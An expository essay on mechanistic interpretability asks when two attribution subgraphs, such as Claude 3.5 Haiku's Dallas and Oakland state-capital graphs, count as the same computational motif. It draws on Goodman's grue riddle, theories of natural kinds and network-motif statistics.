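# When two attribution subgraphs count as the same computational motif

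## Attribution graphs and four ways to call two of them the same

An attribution graph maps the steps a language model took from one prompt to one output. Its nodes represent pieces of the model's internal activity, and the number on each arrow estimates how strongly one piece affected another. These graphs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain the behaviour of neural networks by what happens inside them.

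People who read many of these graphs find patterns that seem to recur. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a set of case studies of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, lists several. In one, a group of nodes affects another group both directly and through an intermediate. Biologists call this a feedforward loop, and they call any small, recurring pattern of connections a motif. But graphs for different prompts always differ in detail, so anyone who claims that a motif recurs needs a rule for counting two different subgraphs (parts of a graph) as the same. At least four such rules are in use, and the same pair of subgraphs can match under one rule but not another.

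### Building the graph

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Attention layers move information between token positions, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers transform it within each position. MLP neurons make poor nodes for a graph because a typical neuron responds to a mixture of unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the MLP layers with a transcoder, which is trained to approximate their outputs using a much larger number of units, called features. Training penalises the transcoder for errors in the approximation and for having many features active at once. The resulting features often have a meaning that can be put into words, such as "this text is about Texas" or "the next word is a capital city".

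*Circuit Tracing*, which extends a method from *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), uses a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The paper's largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Attribution graphs can also be built without a transcoder, as in *ADAG* (2026), which uses MLP neurons as nodes.

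The substitute is imperfect, with a normalised reconstruction error of about 22% for Haiku. So for each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real one. They also freeze the attention patterns (how much each position draws on every other) and the normalisation factors at their values from the original model's run on that prompt. With both changes, the substitute exactly reproduces the model's activations and outputs on that prompt. The error terms enter the graph as nodes with outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, because the method does not explain where they come from.

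Freezing makes the arithmetic simple. The input to any feature becomes a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes, and each contribution is the weight of one edge:

edge weight from *s* to *t* = (activation of *s*) × *w*

Here *w* is the change in the input to *t* per unit of activation in *s*, summed over every route that does not pass through another feature. The edge therefore represents only a direct effect. Effects that pass through other features appear as paths of several edges.

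Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output. Because attention patterns are frozen, the graph doesn't show why attention went to that token. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) recover some of this information by breaking attention scores down into pairs of features, and they concede that for many prompts the original graphs are useless without it. Two edges that look alike in these graphs may therefore exist for different reasons.

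A raw graph can have millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take absolute values of the edge weights and scale them so that the inputs to each node sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix *A*. The total influence of each node on each other node, along paths of every length, is then

*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

They keep the nodes that account for roughly 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for roughly 98% of what remains. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500. They describe the thresholds as arbitrary, but the choice matters a good deal. One acronym prompt gives 236 nodes at a threshold of 0.95, 55 at the default of 0.8 and 27 at 0.7. Papers also use different settings. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) starts from the 4,096 most influential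 features and keeps 95% of edge influence, while *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) starts from 7,500. Some of the difference between two published graphs may therefore come from pruning.

Even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes, so an annotator groups related nodes into supernodes, each treated as one step with one label. In one acronym prompt, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, so the three features go into one supernode. Ameisen and colleagues group features by hand, sometimes by the contexts in which they are active, sometimes by their effect on the output and sometimes by their edges, depending on the claim they want to illustrate. They tried clustering but found no automatic method that met their needs.

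Others have since automated this grouping, partly because it is slow to do by hand. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) estimate that a full manual annotation takes one to two researcher-hours, and they have a language model group the features from their descriptions instead. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) test each feature on a handful of related prompts and group the features by fixed rules. For one prompt on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, their rules sorted 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes, while a human annotator had pinned 21 features into five. The two diagrams depict the same computation with different numbers of supernodes.

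### A trace of one run

This procedure is tied to a single prompt, because the error terms, attention patterns and set of active features all change with the input. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *The Circuits Research Landscape*, a review by researchers from several laboratories, call attribution graphs "execution traces" for this reason. In programming, an execution trace lists the operations a program performed on one input. Similarly, a graph can show how a model computed 57 + 39, but it can't directly show how the model computes *x* + *y* for any two numbers. They observe that discoveries about general algorithms tend to come from studying many related prompts together, and say that merging graphs is work still to be done.

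Merging graphs requires a rule for what to merge with what. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced how a model encodes concepts such as toxicity and sentiment, using 100 prompts for each. The graphs for one concept differed at the periphery, but the features that best predicted the concept appeared 6 to 21 times more often than a random feature would. These graphs could count as a hundred circuits or as one circuit with a varying periphery, and the graphs alone are not enough to decide which. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) does merge graphs, by aligning their concepts across a model's responses, but it presents the result as descriptive only and does not claim to show causal mechanisms.

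### Dallas and Oakland

The best-known pair of graphs comes from Lindsey and colleagues. They gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin", and then the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. Reduced to supernodes, the main chains for Dallas are:

- Dallas → Texas → say Austin → "Austin"
- capital → say a capital → say Austin → "Austin"

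And for Oakland:

- Oakland → California → say Sacramento → "Sacramento"
- capital → say a capital → say Sacramento → "Sacramento"

The Dallas graph also has shortcuts. "Texas" and "say a capital" each connect to the output both directly and through "say Austin". "Dallas" also has positive edges directly to "Austin", which form the feedforward loop mentioned earlier when combined with the two-step path through "Texas".

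These chains describe the substitute model, and the real one might work differently. Researchers check by changing something inside the real model and watching what follows. Three techniques recur in this literature:

- Ablation removes a component's contribution, typically by setting its activation to zero, and measures what changes.
- Activation patching replaces an activation with one recorded on a different run and measures how far the output moves.
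- An interchange intervention is a patch made to test a prediction. The researcher takes the value from another input and states in advance what the output should become if the component carries the information she thinks it carries.

Lindsey and colleagues used a stronger intervention than ablation, clamping features to a negative multiple of their original activation. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital", with little effect on "Texas". When they replaced the Texas features with the California features, the model output "Sacramento". Their procedure holds the earlier layers at fixed values, which guarantees some of the agreement between graph and experiment. They therefore put most weight on changes in the final output.

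### Four criteria

Lindsey and colleagues call the Oakland graph "analogous" to the Dallas one. The two are surely analogous in some sense, but each criterion defines that sense differently.

Under structural matching, two subgraphs are the same motif if some one-to-one pairing of their nodes preserves every edge and its direction and adds none, whatever the nodes stand for. Dallas pairs with Oakland, Texas with California and "say Austin" with "say Sacramento", while "capital" and "say a capital" pair with themselves. The main chains therefore match. Whether the whole graphs match also depends on the shortcuts. Without a direct edge from Oakland to "Sacramento", the two graphs would share the chain but not the loop. The Texas and California supernodes may also contain different numbers of features, so graphs that match as diagrams may not match at the level of individual features.

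Under the shared-features criterion, two subgraphs are the same motif if they share more than a chosen fraction of the features, components or edges found in either. Only the identity of each unit matters, not its label. Birardi and Paulo ran this comparison on Gemma-2-2B. The Dallas and Oakland graphs shared 148 features, of which 119 were in the same supernode in both graphs and 29 were in different ones. Another 55 features appeared only for Dallas and 62 only for Oakland. The Jaccard similarity (items shared divided by items in either set) is therefore 148/265, or about 0.56. There is no obvious threshold for deciding whether that is high enough to call the two graphs the same motif.

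The 119 shared features carry about half the influence in each graph, but Birardi and Paulo find that influence concentrated in the early layers, and they describe features there as mostly basic structural ones, such as those for prepositions. Much of the overlap may arise because the two prompts are the same sentence with one word changed. Dallas and Oakland are also an unusually close pair, at about the 93rd percentile among pairs of US states.

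Under the criterion of equivalent intervention effects, two subgraphs are the same motif if their parts can be paired so that corresponding changes to the two have corresponding effects. If inhibiting "Oakland" weakens "California" and spares "say a capital", as happened with their counterparts in the Dallas graph, that is evidence that this pair matches. The swap that produced "Sacramento" is also evidence, because it means the California features can take the place of the Texas ones in the Dallas computation. Two graphs could pass this test with no features in common. They could also have the same shape and fail it, because an edge in the graph may not correspond to an effect in the real model. Anyone applying the criterion needs to state beforehand which changes count as corresponding and how closely the effects have to agree.

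Two subgraphs share a functional role, and so count as the same motif, if they make the same kind of contribution to the model's behaviour at a stated level of description. Both graphs find the state that contains a city and then that state's capital, so at that level they are the same. At a finer level they differ, because one goes through Texas and the other through California. At a coarser level both recall a fact about a named entity, but so does the graph that Ameisen and colleagues drew for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". In that graph, one path runs from Michael Jordan through basketball features to the answer and another runs from "sport" through "say a sport", with no unnamed intermediate like Texas. Whether it counts as the same motif as the Dallas graph therefore depends on the level of description the analyst chooses.

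The criteria diverge further when the graphs come from different models. *The Circuits Research Landscape* reports that Gemma-2-2B, given its own Dallas prompt, also activates Texas features and then "say Austin" features, with a shortcut alongside this path. This graph resembles the Haiku graph in shape and role. The two graphs cannot be compared by shared features, because the models have separate dictionaries with no features in common.

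### What sameness is, and how one finds out

A criterion states what makes two subgraphs the same motif, and evidence is what a researcher uses to find out whether the criterion holds. The same observation can play either role. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited "Dallas" and saw "Texas" weaken, they were using an intervention as evidence that an edge in their graph exists in the model. Under the intervention criterion, two subgraphs are the same motif if they respond in the same way to such interventions.

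The difference matters when two graphs share few features. On the shared-features criterion, they are different motifs. A researcher who cares about functional role, and was using overlap only as a sign of it, can reply that the transcoder may have divided one concept among several narrow features (feature splitting), and look for other signs. She may be right, but she then needs to say what would count as evidence that the two graphs have different roles.

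All four criteria can be made exact enough to apply, and on at least one reading of each, Dallas and Oakland come out the same. That agreement is of limited use because we have already examined both graphs. A heading is more useful when we can use it to predict something about a graph nobody has examined yet, a property philosophers call projectibility. Suppose a third prompt, about a different city or perhaps about a founder and a company, produces a graph that qualifies for the same heading, but nobody has yet suppressed its middle step or looked for a shortcut. What can we infer about that graph from the other two?

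## What makes a category support prediction

Reasoning from the Dallas and Oakland graphs to a third graph is induction, and induction depends on the categories we already use to sort things. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) with a category that fits every observation so far but gives absurd predictions.

### Green and grue

David Hume argued in 1739 that past regularities do not, by themselves, justify predictions about the future. Goodman's "new riddle of induction" remains even if we set Hume's doubt aside, because we still have to choose which regularities to trust.

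Pick a future time *t*. In the version that Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, gives, an object is grue if somebody observes it before *t* and it is green, or if nobody observes it before *t* and it is blue. Every emerald anyone has observed is green. Since *t* has not arrived, every one of them is also grue. The evidence for "all emeralds are green" is therefore, emerald for emerald, the evidence for "all emeralds are grue". Yet the two hypotheses disagree about emeralds that nobody observes until after *t*. On the first they are green, and on the second they are blue. (No emerald changes colour on either hypothesis.)

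Goodman argued that we can't disqualify "grue" just because its definition mentions a time, since which definitions mention a time depends on which words we start with. Let "bleen" cover blue things observed before *t* and green things not observed before *t*. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention a time to define "green", as "grue if observed before *t*, and otherwise bleen".

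Goodman's own answer is that "green" is better entrenched than "grue", because people have used "green" in a great many predictions and "grue" in almost none. When two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well and conflict, we should drop the one whose predicate is less entrenched. Entrenchment belongs to the set of things a word picks out, so a French speaker's "vert" shares it. A new predicate can also gain some entrenchment from a more general one. If we have opened many bags of marbles from a stack and each held a single colour, one red marble from a new bag is good reason to expect the rest of that bag to be red.

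### A motif that fits every graph so far

The same construction works for attribution graphs. Take prompts of the form "Fact: the capital of the state containing [city] is". Call a graph for such a prompt two-step if its main path from the city to the answer runs through the state, and direct if no state lies between them. Then call a graph *twirect* if

- it is two-step and somebody draws it before 2030, or
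- it is direct and nobody draws it before 2030.

A graph is "twirect" if it is two-step and drawn before 2030, or direct and not drawn before then. Lindsey and colleagues have already drawn the Dallas and Oakland graphs, which are two-step, so both are also twirect. The same will be true of every two-step graph drawn before 2030. Until then the two categories have the same instances, so any measurement on those instances counts equally for both, and trying more cities cannot separate the two hypotheses. Suppose nobody tries Seattle until 2031. If graphs for these prompts are two-step, Seattle's will run through Washington, and inhibiting the Washington features should weaken "Olympia". If they are twirect, the path will go straight from Seattle to Olympia, with no middle step to inhibit.

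None of the four criteria for sameness would group a two-step graph with a direct one, at least at the level of detail used here. That rules out "twirect", but it doesn't explain why sameness of shape, features, or role should carry over to new prompts.

Frank Jackson proposed a diagnosis of the original riddle in his 1975 paper "Grue". The emeralds we have seen are grue only because we saw them before *t*. If nobody had looked, they would still have been green, and so not grue. Jackson's rule is that we should not extend a property to unobserved cases if we know that the observed ones would have lacked it if they had not been observed. Extending "twirect" to new graphs breaks this rule, because if nobody had drawn the Dallas graph before 2030, Haiku would have worked in the same way, but the graph would not have been twirect.

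Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their case studies come from those successes. If motifs are common in the case studies partly because a clear motif makes a graph readable, we should expect to find motifs less often in graphs for other prompts.

Scorzato stresses that a real solution to the riddle must handle more than "grue" itself. Banning dates from definitions would not be enough for motifs either, because a category can depend on the examined prompts without mentioning them. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), a philosophical analysis of what it takes for a network to implement an algorithm, describes how this could happen by accident. Researchers often train a search procedure to find the part of a network that carries some variable. A more powerful procedure overfits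 more easily, so the variable it finds may exist only on the narrow set of inputs used in the search.

The same paper discusses an extreme case, a theorem by Sutter and colleagues (2025). If any correspondence between a network's internal states and an algorithm's steps is allowed, then under fairly weak conditions every network that performs a task implements every algorithm for it. These correspondences are very complicated, and Sutter and colleagues had great trouble finding them in practice. But because they exist, finding a correspondence that fits the data is weak evidence that it will fit new data.

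### Words with a record elsewhere

Goodman's rule excludes "twirect" because the word has no history of successful prediction, but the rule helps less with the labels researchers use. Lindsey and colleagues describe Haiku as planning when features for a possible rhyme become active before it writes the line that is to end with that rhyme. They also call some of its addition features "lookup table" features because each responds to a particular pair of final digits. Both terms have long histories of successful prediction. If a person has planned a route, we expect her to be able to describe it and to look for another if a road is closed. If she has looked up a number in a table, we expect that correcting that entry will change that answer and no others.

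These expectations come from experience with people, not subgraphs. "Planning" may be a new category when applied to subgraphs, with hardly any record of its own to base predictions on. Or it may be the old category, which has always covered anything that plans, whatever it is made of. In that case the existing record counts, but we need evidence beyond the label that this subgraph belongs to the category.

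The marbles example suggests a solution. If very different kinds of planner tend to share certain properties, we might reasonably expect a new kind to share them too. But this claim covers networks as well as people, so evidence from people alone does not establish it. One reason for caution is that language models differ from human minds in running many dissimilar mechanisms in parallel (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*). If one mechanism picks a rhyme in advance and another can find one at the last moment, blocking the first might change very little, whereas blocking a human poet's plan would change a lot.

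Labels coined for networks could eventually become entrenched through their own record of successful predictions, but that entrenchment wouldn't explain why the predictions succeeded.

### Clusters and what holds them together

Richard Boyd, a philosopher of science, explained why some categories support prediction by appealing to causes in the world rather than to our habits. On his account, a natural kind is a "homeostatic property cluster", a set of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. No single property is essential, so members can vary and the kind's borders can be fuzzy. We can still predict from one member to the next because our categories correspond to the causes that sustain the cluster.

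Diseases are categories that support prediction. *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* (2026) argues that what goes wrong in the body is a mechanism that explains why a disease's symptoms, biological signs, prognosis and response to treatment tend to go together. A doctor who recognises the symptoms can therefore predict which treatment is likely to work.

Three things could make a motif support prediction. The first is shared machinery. If the model uses the same features and connections whenever a prompt asks for a state's capital, that is a reason to expect the Seattle graph to respond to interventions as the Dallas graph did. The second is training, which may have pushed different parts of the network towards similar solutions to similar problems. The third is the method of drawing the graphs. The direct links that a cross-layer transcoder allows between distant layers might make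 shortcuts common in the graphs whether or not they are common in the model. A motif that was common because of the transcoder would keep appearing in new graphs, but predictions from it about experiments on the model itself would fail.

Matthew Slater (2015) proposed keeping Boyd's clusters and dropping the mechanism. On his view, a cluster only needs to be stable enough that having some of the properties reliably indicates having the rest. This would suit a motif catalogue, since nobody would need to know why the properties go together. Onishi and Serpico (2021), in *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms*, object that stability alone cannot account for predictions about properties discovered later. In their example, biologists found that a young planthopper (a small jumping insect) had tiny gears on its hind legs, which synchronise the legs when it jumps. Biologists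 could reasonably expect other young planthoppers to have the gears too, because so complex a structure must have some genetic, developmental or evolutionary cause that the others are likely to share. Knowing only which properties had gone together before would have given them no reason to expect this.

The same difficulty arises for motifs when a set of graphs has been compared for shape but not yet tested by intervention. Their similar shapes alone give no reason to expect a new property, such as similar responses to intervention. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which assesses interpretability research by standards from the philosophy of science, warns that describing and categorising more and more observations without seeking general laws tends to produce description rather than explanation.

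### Lumping and splitting

If mechanisms define kinds, we have to be able to count mechanisms. We would split schizophrenia into two disorders if we discovered that it has two different mechanisms, and lump major and minor depression together if we discovered that they share one. *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (Craver, 2009) argues that the causal facts alone do not settle such counts. Human convention partly determines which mechanisms define a kind, when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism ends and another begins.

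The Dallas mechanism might or might not include the "capital" branch, or the attention heads that carry information about Texas to the last token. Where pruning draws the boundary depends on the threshold. Whether the Dallas and Oakland mechanisms are of the same type depends on how abstractly we describe them. Craver, whom Onishi and Serpico quote, argues that we can't settle this by ignoring differences that have no causal effect, because any detectable difference has some effect, and calling an effect too small to matter is a judgement about our interests.

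Causes also don't correspond one-to-one with mechanisms. People acquire HIV in several ways but develop the same disease process, while syphilis can develop differently in different circumstances. Similarly, two training runs might produce the same circuit by different routes. Grouping circuits by how they arose would then give different groups than grouping them by how they now work.

Muhammad Ali Khalidi (2018) tried to account for natural kinds without mechanisms in the strict sense by identifying them with the highly connected nodes of causal networks, those from which many arrows lead to other properties. This approach is attractive for attribution graphs because their arrows can be counted. But Onishi and Serpico show that the count depends on how we draw the network. Suppose that property *Q*₁ produces *P* when combined with either *Q*₂ or *Q*₃. We can draw one node for "*Q*₁ and either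 *Q*₂ or *Q*₃", with one arrow to *P*, or separate nodes for "*Q*₁ and *Q*₂" and "*Q*₁ and *Q*₃", each with its own arrow to *P*. The causal facts are the same in both drawings. An annotator makes the same choice when forming a supernode, and merging three "digital" features into one changes the number of arrows without changing the model.

Benjamin Jantzen (2015) suggested classifying systems by the changes that make no difference to them, much as a chemist identifies an unknown solution by adding reagents one at a time and noting which have no effect. For the capital prompts, one such change would be replacing Dallas with Houston, since the answer should still be Austin. The proposal is close to the criterion of equivalent intervention effects, and it also allows systems of the same kind to have different parts. Onishi and Serpico doubt that it removes human interests from classification,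 because somebody has to choose which changes matter. If every possible change counted, each person would be a separate kind, since people differ in their allergies and in countless other reactions. With millions of features to ablate, each prompt would probably be a separate kind too.

Onishi and Serpico conclude that we cannot eliminate interests from an account of natural kinds, but they don't think this makes kinds arbitrary. We choose the purpose, but whether a classification serves it depends on the world. A researcher who wants to redirect an answer by swapping in another state's features can group Dallas and Oakland together. If she wants to find where the model stores facts about Texas, she should keep them separate. She could be wrong in either case, because whether the swap works and where the facts are stored depend on the model.

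This seems the right response to Craver. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) defend a similar view of networks in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, rejecting the assumption that each network has one true decomposition into parts. Feature splitting, for example, looks like a defect if there is a single correct set of features, but different levels of detail may suit different purposes. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

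Convergence across models might support categories that depend less on our purposes. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) argues that if networks discover real patterns, different architectures should arrive at the same ones. According to *Evaluating Explanations*, the search for representations and algorithms common to many models has had mixed results. Even clear convergence would not settle Craver's question about abstraction, since two models could both find the state before the capital but differ in how they do each step.

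### Leaving out the parts

Putting Dallas and Oakland in one category leaves out at least the names of the states. Levy and Bechtel (2013), in *Abstraction and the organization of mechanisms*, argue that such omissions can improve an explanation. When the pattern of causal connections is what matters, we can ignore the specifics of the parts and use tools such as graph theory to work out how any mechanism with those connections will behave. They illustrate this with biological research on network motifs.

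The loop in the Dallas graph shows how this works. Let *x* be the activity of "Dallas", *y* that of "Texas" and *z* the model's tendency to output "Austin". Let *a* be the effect of *x* on *y* per unit, *b* the effect of *y* on *z*, and *c* the direct effect of *x* on *z*. If we change *x* by a small amount *d* and let *y* respond, *z* changes by

(*ab* + *c*) × *d*

If we hold *y* fixed, *z* changes by only *cd*, so we remove a fraction *ab*/(*ab* + *c*) of the effect. The same formula holds if *y* is California instead of Texas, provided that effects add up and no feature switches on or off. The fraction depends only on the ratio of *ab* to *c*, which would be hard to spot in a list of every feature in the graph.

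We also leave out too much if we drop the weights and keep only the arrows. Loops with the same shape can respond differently when we hold *y* fixed. With *ab* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.2, holding *y* fixed removes three quarters of the effect. With *ab* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.6, it removes one quarter. With *ab* = 0.6 and *c* = −0.2, it changes the total effect from 0.4 to −0.2, so more "Dallas" would make "Austin" less likely. The shape alone supports a much weaker prediction, that holding the middle step fixed will remove the effect entirely if there is no direct arrow and no other route.

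Which details we can leave out depends on what we want to explain. *Mechanistic Abstraction* (2016) argues that even an ideally complete mechanistic explanation leaves out detail, partly because we use abstraction to identify the parts and relations that produce a general phenomenon. We can ignore which state *y* stands for when predicting the fraction above, but not when predicting whether the next word is "Austin" or "Sacramento".

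### A definition relative to a property and a range

The arguments so far suggest that we should not ask whether a motif is projectible without saying for what and where. A usable definition is this:

**A motif *M* is projectible relative to a property *P* and a range of prompts *R* if finding *P* in examined instances of *M* from *R* gives good reason to expect *P* in unexamined instances of *M* from *R*.**

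The good reason to expect a motif to support prediction may be a shared cause of the kind Boyd had in mind, or a record of successful predictions on prompts that weren't used to define the motif. It helps to have both, because the supposed cause may not operate and the predictions may have succeeded by luck.

To apply the definition, we have to be able to recognise an instance of *M* without first checking for *P*. If we count a graph as two-step only after seeing that inhibiting the state weakens the answer, then inhibition will weaken the answer in every two-step graph by definition. *P* should also be more common among instances of *M* than among other graphs from *R*. Otherwise the prediction may be correct, but identifying the motif didn't help us make it. For example, nearly every attribution graph has error nodes, so we can predict them equally well without identifying a motif.

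The range *R* matters just as much. Among graphs drawn before 2030, "twirect" is as projectible as "two-step" because it picks out the same graphs. It becomes less projectible only when the range includes later graphs. We therefore have to specify *R* without referring to which prompts anyone has examined, and then sample from all of it.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* gives an example of how a category can apply to a narrower range of inputs than expected. A child learns to judge whether two shapes are the same, whether two faces have the same expression, and whether those two judgements agree. If she has learned a general method and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, she should still succeed when arrows replace the faces. If she fails, the step we had labelled "same" detected sameness only within a limited domain. The paper argues that a network will extend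 an algorithm to new inputs only if it can map them onto the right values of the algorithm's variables, and that this is more likely when those variables correspond to states native to how the network works.

For the two-step motif, *P* might be that replacing the state's features with another state's makes the model answer with the other state's capital, and *R* might be English prompts about cities in the United States. The successful swap of California for Texas then gives some reason to expect the same result for Seattle. It gives less reason to expect a similar result for a founder and a company, where the facts differ and the model may well use other features. It gives hardly any reason to expect a direct edge from "Seattle" to "Olympia", because a swap can succeed with or without that edge.

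## Evidence from graph shape

Shape is the easiest place to look for a projectible category, because a computer can compare nodes and arrows before anyone has interpreted the features. Biologists have also argued for two decades about whether a circuit's shape reveals what it does, and much of that argument applies to attribution subgraphs.

### Exact and approximate matches

Mathematicians call the strict form of structural matching isomorphism. In symbols, a one-to-one pairing *f* of the nodes of graph *G* with those of graph *H* must satisfy, for every two nodes *u* and *v* of *G*:

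*G* has an edge from *u* to *v* if and only if *H* has an edge from *f*(*u*) to *f*(*v*)

The condition ignores weights, signs and labels, so the chain from Dallas through Texas to "Austin" is isomorphic to every other three-node chain, including one that carries a digit in a sum.

We find a pattern in a larger graph by looking for a subgraph isomorphic to the pattern, so we have to decide which edges a subgraph includes. An induced subgraph includes every edge between the chosen nodes. The Dallas graph has a direct edge from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the induced subgraph on "Dallas", Texas and "Austin" is a feedforward loop, not a chain. If a subgraph can leave edges out, the same three nodes count as both a feedforward loop and a chain. This choice alone could lead two catalogues to list different numbers of chains for the same graph.

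Exact matching is also brittle, because one weak edge near the pruning threshold can decide whether two graphs match. A measure that tolerates small differences is edit distance, the smallest number of changes (adding or deleting a node or an edge) that makes one graph isomorphic to the other. We can call two graphs the same if the distance is small enough.

But two graphs can be a small distance apart and still describe different computations. In the loop formed by "Dallas", Texas and "Austin", deleting the direct edge from "Dallas" to "Austin" takes one change. Splitting the Texas supernode into two, each with an edge from "Dallas" and an edge to "Austin", takes three changes, because it adds one node and two edges. Yet the split is only a different way of drawing the same computation, while the deletion changes how much of the effect of "Dallas" should remain when we hold Texas fixed.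 We could count a split as fewer changes, or add to the distance when paired nodes have different labels, but then we would be relying on knowledge of what the nodes do, not just on shape.

### Counting patterns against chance

A graph with hundreds of nodes contains many small patterns, and some will recur by chance. Milo and colleagues (2002), in *Network Motifs*, therefore counted a pattern of connections as a motif only if it occurred significantly more often than in randomised networks. Most interpretability researchers use the word more broadly. Milo and colleagues found motifs in networks from biochemistry, neurobiology, ecology and engineering, and the motifs of food webs differed from those of gene networks.

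The method starts with a count. For every set of three nodes, we record which pattern of arrows connects them. There are 16 possible patterns, which the network-analysis library igraph lists, from three unconnected nodes to three nodes with arrows both ways between every pair. Four nodes of the Dallas graph are enough to show how the count works. Their edges run from Dallas to Texas and "Austin", from Texas to "say Austin" and "Austin", and from "say Austin" to "Austin". Four nodes give four sets of three:

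- Dallas, Texas, "Austin": feedforward loop
- Texas, say Austin, "Austin": feedforward loop
- Dallas, Texas, say Austin: chain
- Dallas, say Austin, "Austin": two nodes pointing to a third

To find out whether two loops is a lot, we need a null model, a rule for generating random graphs to compare with. The usual rule keeps the number of arrows into and out of each node. *Analysis of feedforward loops*, a teaching text, describes it as cutting every arrow in half and tying each loose head to a randomly chosen loose tail. After doing this many times, we compute

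*Z* = (observed count − mean random count) / standard deviation of the random counts

*Book Review: Design Principles of Biological Circuits*, which covers a textbook by the biologist Uri Alon, reports that the gene network of the bacterium *E. coli* has 424 nodes, 519 connections and 42 feedforward loops. Random networks have 1.7 ± 1.3 feedforward loops, so *Z* = (42 − 1.7)/1.3 = 31, and chance is not a credible explanation for the difference under this null model.

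The method fails on the four-node piece of the Dallas graph. "Austin" has three incoming arrows, which must come from the three other nodes. That uses up the only arrow out of "say Austin" and leaves one each from Dallas and Texas. If no node may point to itself, Dallas must point to Texas, and Texas to "say Austin". Every random version is therefore the original graph, so the standard deviation is zero and *Z* is undefined. Larger graphs can be rewired in more ways, but in a graph of any size, holding more properties fixed in the null model leaves fewer that the test can find unusual.

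*Z* also tends to grow with the size of the network. In a 2004 follow-up, Milo's group therefore divided each score by the length of the whole list of scores:

*P*ᵢ = *Z*ᵢ / √(*Z*₁² + *Z*₂² + … )

Suppose a graph has scores of 12, 4 and −3 for three patterns. The vector of scores has length √(144 + 16 + 9) = 13, so the normalised profile is (0.92, 0.31, −0.23). A larger graph with scores of 24, 8 and −6 has the same profile. We can compare two profiles by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they are identical. A graph with scores of 4, 12 and −3 has a cosine similarity of 105/169, or about 0.62, with each of the first two.

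Milo's group used these profiles to sort whole networks into "superfamilies". One superfamily contained gene networks, signalling networks in mammalian cells and networks of neurons. Sorting networks is a different task from deciding whether two subgraphs of one network are the same motif, but the profiles could still be useful if they differed between graphs for different kinds of prompt.

### A census of 99 graphs

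Lindsey and colleagues called part of the Dallas graph a "coherent feedforward loop", using Alon's name for a pattern they had noticed by eye. They did not count such loops or compare the number with what chance would produce. Michael Kenney has since done both with a tool called circuit-motifs. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) list the tool in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* among community projects that work with graphs from Neuronpedia, a public interpretability site.

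Kenney ran the three-node count on 99 attribution graphs from nine categories, including arithmetic, code, factual recall and safety. As a null model, he compared each graph with 1,000 rewired versions of it. The feedforward loop was more common than chance in all 99 graphs, with a mean *Z* of 25.7. The chain was more common than chance in 97% of them, with a mean *Z* of 19.8.

These results are weak evidence. The forum where Kenney posted them automatically rejected the write-up under a rule against text that relies on a language model. The write-up also contains at least one slip. It calls the second pattern a chain but describes a node with arrows to two others, which is a different pattern.

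Even if the numbers are right, they suggest that the loop is a poor category for sorting computations. An excess of loops in a new graph, like the error nodes found in nearly every graph, gives us no reason to expect that the task is state capitals rather than arithmetic. The whole profile is little better at distinguishing task types, since the cosine similarity between the average profiles of any two types ranged from 0.90 to 0.998.

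Kenney also shuffled the task labels 10,000 times and found no two task types significantly more alike than expected by chance. This is the wrong direction to test, because if shape distinguished tasks, real task groups would be *less* alike than random groups. Kenney mentions that random groups lay closer to the overall average than the real ones, so shape may differ slightly between tasks. Scores for 11 of the 16 patterns also differed significantly between task types. But raw *Z*-scores for the loop rise steeply with the number of edges (a rank correlation of 0.86), so if Kenney used raw scores here, part of the difference may be due to some tasks producing bigger graphs.

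A more telling comparison used 21 prompts that each had two graphs of Claude Haiku, one made with a cross-layer transcoder and one with a per-layer transcoder, whose features contribute only to their own layer. If the loop score reflected how the model handled a prompt, prompts that scored high in one set of graphs should tend to score high in the other. The correlation was about zero. A weak relationship could go unnoticed with only 21 prompts, but the result counts against treating the loop score as a description of the model.

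The choice of transcoder also affected which pattern ranked first. Loops led in all 21 per-layer graphs, while chains led narrowly in 13 of the 21 cross-layer graphs. On these figures, the excess of loops was slightly weaker in the cross-layer graphs, although their long direct links might have been expected to produce more loops.

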